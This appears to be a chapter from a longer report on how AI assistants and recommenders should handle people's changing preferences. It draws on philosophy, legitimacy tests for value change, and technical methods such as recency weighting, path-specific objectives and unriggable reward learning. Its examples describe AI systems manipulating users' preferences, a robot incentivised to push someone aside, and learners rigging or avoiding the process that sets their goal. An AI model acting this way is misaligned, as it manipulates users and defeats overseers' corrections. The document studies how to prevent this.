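Anyone who approves of Diana's exercise but not of Bob's conspiracy theories must be relying on something besides their scores. It could be a view about whether earlier or later preferences count for more, or about how the change came about. Philosophers debated both questions long before reward models existed.

### Whose preferences count

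Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain is and how much the person values staying dry. If her values will change before the effects of a choice arrive, it's unclear which values she should use to make it. This problem hardly matters for umbrellas but matters a lot for someone deciding whether to become a parent.

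In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described someone who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. Years later he has stopped, and Parfit expected most people to deny that he still has a reason to write poems. But a theory that counts all of a person's desires equally, whenever he has them, implies that he does, and Parfit used this to argue against such theories.

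This suggests that an assistant should follow the latest instructions. But people honour some past wishes, as another of Parfit's cases shows. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit an estate and signs it over to the peasants in advance. He makes his wife promise never to let him cancel the gift, whatever he says when he is older. Many readers think she should keep that promise. Alice's request about fast food puts her assistant in a similar position.

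Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) concerns people whose preferences shrink to fit their options, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well a society treats people, because someone with few options may have learned to want little. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, that a system serving the preferences people form under bad institutions helps keep those institutions in place.

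An objection to Elster is that unnoticed adjustment is often healthy. A runner who injures her knee and gradually comes to love coaching has adapted to what she can still do, and nobody would want her AI assistant to treat the new preference as suspect.

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. Paul's examples are becoming a vampire and, more realistically, having a first child. A person can't know beforehand what either is like, and the experience may change what she cares about. Paul suggests that she decide partly on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

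Critics reply that she could ask parents how satisfied they are instead of trying to imagine parenthood. But parents who say they are happy are judging by preferences that parenthood may have given them. Their satisfaction can't settle the matter, because by the same standard Bob should become a conspiracy theorist if people who have become conspiracy theorists are satisfied.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a committee. Each self scores the options, and each option gets a weighted average of those scores. The person has considerable freedom in setting the weights. With Bob's scores, doing nothing wins only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight.

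The selves may not use the same scale, which is also the difficulty with adding up Bob's scores. If the believer doubled all his scores, the threshold would rise to 78%. An assistant would also have to get the weights from someone, and the two Bobs would probably suggest different ones.

### Four tests for an acceptable change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann focuses on how a change happens rather than whose preferences prevail. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In the examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz at first, but a recommender system keeps showing Finley videos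 about it.

Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how much the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change passes easily, Elsa's fails, and Finley's is in between.

This combines two common tests of whether a change is acceptable, consent and reversibility. People may also ask whether the later self endorses the change and whether it came through reasons the person can inspect. The table applies all four tests to Finley and to two invented cases. Leo is a nine-year-old whose school makes him read novels until he loves them. Omar seeks therapy for a fear of company and comes to enjoy being with people.

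| | Leo's schooling | Omar's therapy | Finley's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self would consent | No, he would rather play football | Yes, though he can't foresee everything he will want afterwards | Nobody asked, but Finley might not have minded |
| The later self endorses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It came through reasons the person can inspect | Partly, since his class discusses the books | Partly for talking therapy, hardly at all for medication | Finley can judge the music, but can't see why the feed chose it |
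| The person can reverse it | He can stop reading novels, but can't unlearn how to read | He can stop going, but the fear may not return | Finley can close the app, but the new habits may remain |

Requiring the earlier self's consent would rule out much of childhood education, which is why parents consent for their children. Even for adults, small steps can get around the requirement. Suppose a feed raises a man's support for a policy from 50 to 80, one point at a time. He might accept each step because it is so close to his current view, even though at 50 he would have refused to move to 80. To prevent this, he would have to consent to where the steps lead, which the company running the feed may not know.

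Later endorsement doesn't help to sort the cases, because all three pass that test and Elsa would too. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use a version of it to constrain what a system may do. They judge the whole course of events by the person's final preferences and limit how dissatisfied she may be with it. This limit alone would permit any manipulation thorough enough to leave no regrets, so they also limit how far the system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total.

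*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, has a stricter rubric for spotting distorted values. It requires explicit evidence that the user connects the change, or her regret about it, to what the chatbot said. For example, she might later describe feeling "talked into" a moral position. This should avoid many false alarms, but it will miss influence that the user never notices, such as the influence of the agreeable chatbots that people rated as unbiased.

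The answer may also depend on when someone asks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's value priorities shifted sharply after they used a chatbot as a thinking partner, although the chatbot named no values and didn't argue for a side. The shift had receded by the next task. But in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement persisted for 14 days. A person's endorsement is therefore more convincing if she gives it after a long break from whatever changed her.

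If a change in preferences were acceptable only when the person could inspect the reasons for it, changes caused by antidepressants and most acquired tastes would be excluded. People come to like olives by eating them, and nobody thinks that's illegitimate. This requirement is more useful for political and moral views, provided that the person can also check whether the reasons are true. The most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments gave people plenty of reasons, many of them inaccurate.

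Reversibility matters most while the change is still happening. Nobody objects to literacy for being permanent, but a student or patient who can't leave can reasonably complain. Reversibility is also the easiest test for a company to build into a product. After 20 jazz videos in Finley's feed, the company could ask whether Finley wants more and offer to restore the old recommendations.

For adults, I would put most weight on whether they consented to the process and were free to stop, and I would use whether they endorse the change after a break as a check.

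### Giving recent choices more weight

Most learning methods don't test whether a change in preferences was acceptable. Son and colleagues assume that a person's present preferences are the ones that matter. When they fit the model, they weight each comparison by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest comparison has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, and the one before that γ².

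Consider again the user who made 100 choices while preferring blunt answers by 1 and then 100 while preferring gentle ones by 1. Treating each choice as one time step gives these results:

| γ | Fitted gap in favour of gentle answers (the true gap is now 1) | Typical error for a user who never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all choices count equally) | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

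With a γ of 0.95, the model's estimate almost matches her current preferences. But it effectively uses only about 39 of the 200 choices, so the estimate is much less precise for a user whose preferences never changed.

The best γ depends on how much preferences drift. In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set it to 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of features the model uses to score answers, and T is the number of time steps. With 8 features and 100 time steps, γ is 0.95 if B is 2 and 0.90 if B is 8. They assume that B is known, but for real people it isn't. The long panels suggest that most attitudes drift very slowly, which favours a γ close to 1, but a preference about how an assistant formats its reports could change in a day.

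In one simulation, Son and colleagues gradually changed Americans' answers to survey questions into those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Their method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each question didn't help much.

Real inconsistency is harder to interpret. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past drinking. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons were repeated across sessions. On average, people changed their answers to these about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

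Someone with a fixed Bradley–Terry gap of 2 between two options would still depart from her usual answer 12% of the time, so these figures alone don't show that anyone's preferences changed. But for the least consistent group, models trained on one session generally became less accurate at predicting later choices, which suggests that some people's preferences did change.

Others came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that the right method depends on the cause. Giving recent choices more weight suits a considered change, while a method that tolerates random errors suits fatigue. A company can't tell which explanation is correct from the choices alone, so it would have to ask people for their reasons.

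Recency weighting also does not protect against influence. If a chatbot briefly shifts someone's priorities and the company records her ratings straight afterwards, those ratings get the most weight. In Bob's case, the method would soon give little weight to what he wanted before he saw any conspiracy theories.

### Taking away the reward for influence

Other methods try to stop the learner from gaining by changing its target. The penalised recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* works in three steps. First, a model learns from past records how users' preferences respond to what they see. It then simulates how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender and under one that picks items at random. Finally, training scores each recommendation separately by the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and those they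 would have developed with the random recommender.

The ordinary long-term recommender scored −1.09 and the penalised one 4.57 when judged by the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. The method allows preferences to change, but it penalises any departure from a few trusted trajectories. A reading app that taught Leo to love novels could therefore incur a penalty. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they depend on the catalogue. If 70% of a service's videos are celebrity gossip, the "natural" user, who gets random recommendations, will have seen a lot of it.

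In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the reward for influence instead of penalising the change. In their example, a robot fetching ice cream can take a long route, which earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, or a short one, which earns 10. A person is standing in the way on the short route, and the robot could push them into the river.

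Farquhar and colleagues score the robot's plans as if the person had stayed on the path. Under that assumption the short way is still blocked, so the robot gains nothing by pushing the person and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot may then use the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

For a recommender, the person's position becomes the user's preferences. The system gets credit for clicks only as if those preferences had developed along a baseline, and designers can set the baseline in three ways:

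- simulate the preferences under another policy, such as random recommendations;
- use a rule for how preferences normally develop;
- hold them fixed at their current state.

In a simulation, all three slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw.

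The method is therefore safe only if untargeted influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this might be true for political beliefs, since most people can think critically and others pull them in many directions. The later experiment on X is evidence against relying on this, because X's algorithm shifted people's political priorities, possibly without targeting them.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. It gives the example of a child who will accept whatever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. Even if asking the mother lost the child a point whichever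 career was right, the child would still ask her, and get 9 points instead of 1.

A learner may also avoid finding out what people want. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the program never asked them. Without an answer, it counted half of the banker's reward, so going straight for the money earned it nearly 5 points by its own calculation.

A learning process is unriggable if nothing the learner does changes the expected result, but the learner can still gain by manipulating it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

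Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a learning process that the system can't influence at all, so that its actions can only reveal facts about the goal. One way is to tell the system to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned it on. The system could write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what people would have written.

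This approach allows preferences to change, as long as there is a fact about how they would have developed without the system. But it conflicts with the freedom to change course. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice can correct her assistant, it may be able to influence her corrections, but if she can't, it may lock her in.

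### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by having an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, rather than aim at preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a tutor shouldn't do a pupil's homework even if the pupil would rate it highly, and applying that standard doesn't require working out whether the pupil's present or future self is the authentic one.

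*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that a rater comparing two answers may be judging which is the better example of its kind, rather than saying what she personally wants. A company should therefore read its data as a possible record of norms, which can still go out of date, just as preferences can.

Agreed norms only need to last until the next negotiation, which is a weaker assumption than that individual preferences are stable. But AI systems may have influenced the negotiators' own preferences. The role of a general-purpose assistant is also vague. People may agree that a tutor should encourage effort and still disagree about whether an assistant should remind an adult of her diet.

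### When nobody is unexposed

Several of these methods depend on knowing how people would have developed without the system. Once AI use is widespread, researchers can't find this out by turning off one user's assistant, because the user's friends, teachers and newspapers still use other assistants. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites evidence that language models already influence how people use language, and this influence would reach even people who never use a chatbot.

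The usual remedy is a holdout group, a random set of people who don't get the system. Suppose an assistant raises each user's support for a policy by 4 points directly, and everyone's support by another 6 through what other users say and write. Comparing users with the holdout group would show an effect of 4 points, although the total effect on users is 10. If people in the holdout group switched to a rival assistant that raised their support by 3 points, the measured effect would fall to 1.

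Withholding the assistant from whole schools or towns would capture more of the influence between friends, but not the influence of national media. Holdout groups still work well for narrower questions. The 14-day experiment on moral values had a control group, so the researchers could separate the chatbot's effect from any change that comes from rating the same acts again.

Panels that began before chatbots show how quickly people used to change. The American and Dutch surveys from 2006 to 2020 could inform the rule for normal development that Farquhar and colleagues need. If attitudes now drift twice as fast, the cause could be chatbots, but it could also be a war or a recession. The rule would also be of little use for predicting how one particular person would have developed. And many people in the panels already used social media, so the surveys don't show how people change without exposure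 to algorithms.

Comparing identical twins when only one uses an assistant would have the same weakness as the Norwegian study of schooling, because the twins may differ in some other way that explains why only one uses it. Twins who talk to each other would also pass on some of the assistant's effect. Researchers could solve the first problem by randomly choosing which twin gets access. If twins' views correlate at 0.60, such a study would need about 40% as many people as one comparing strangers.

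But asking ordinary participants the same questions before the experiment would do slightly better. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.80, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the number of participants needed to 36% of what it would otherwise be, and such participants are much easier to find than identical twins.

None of these designs can reproduce a world without AI, so designers may have to choose a realistic alternative as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education this could be a human tutor. For a feed, it could be one the user sets up herself. The comparison shows whether the system changes people more, or in worse ways, than an alternative they could have used. Someone outside the company should check the choice of baseline, because any feed would look harmless compared with a sufficiently manipulative rival.
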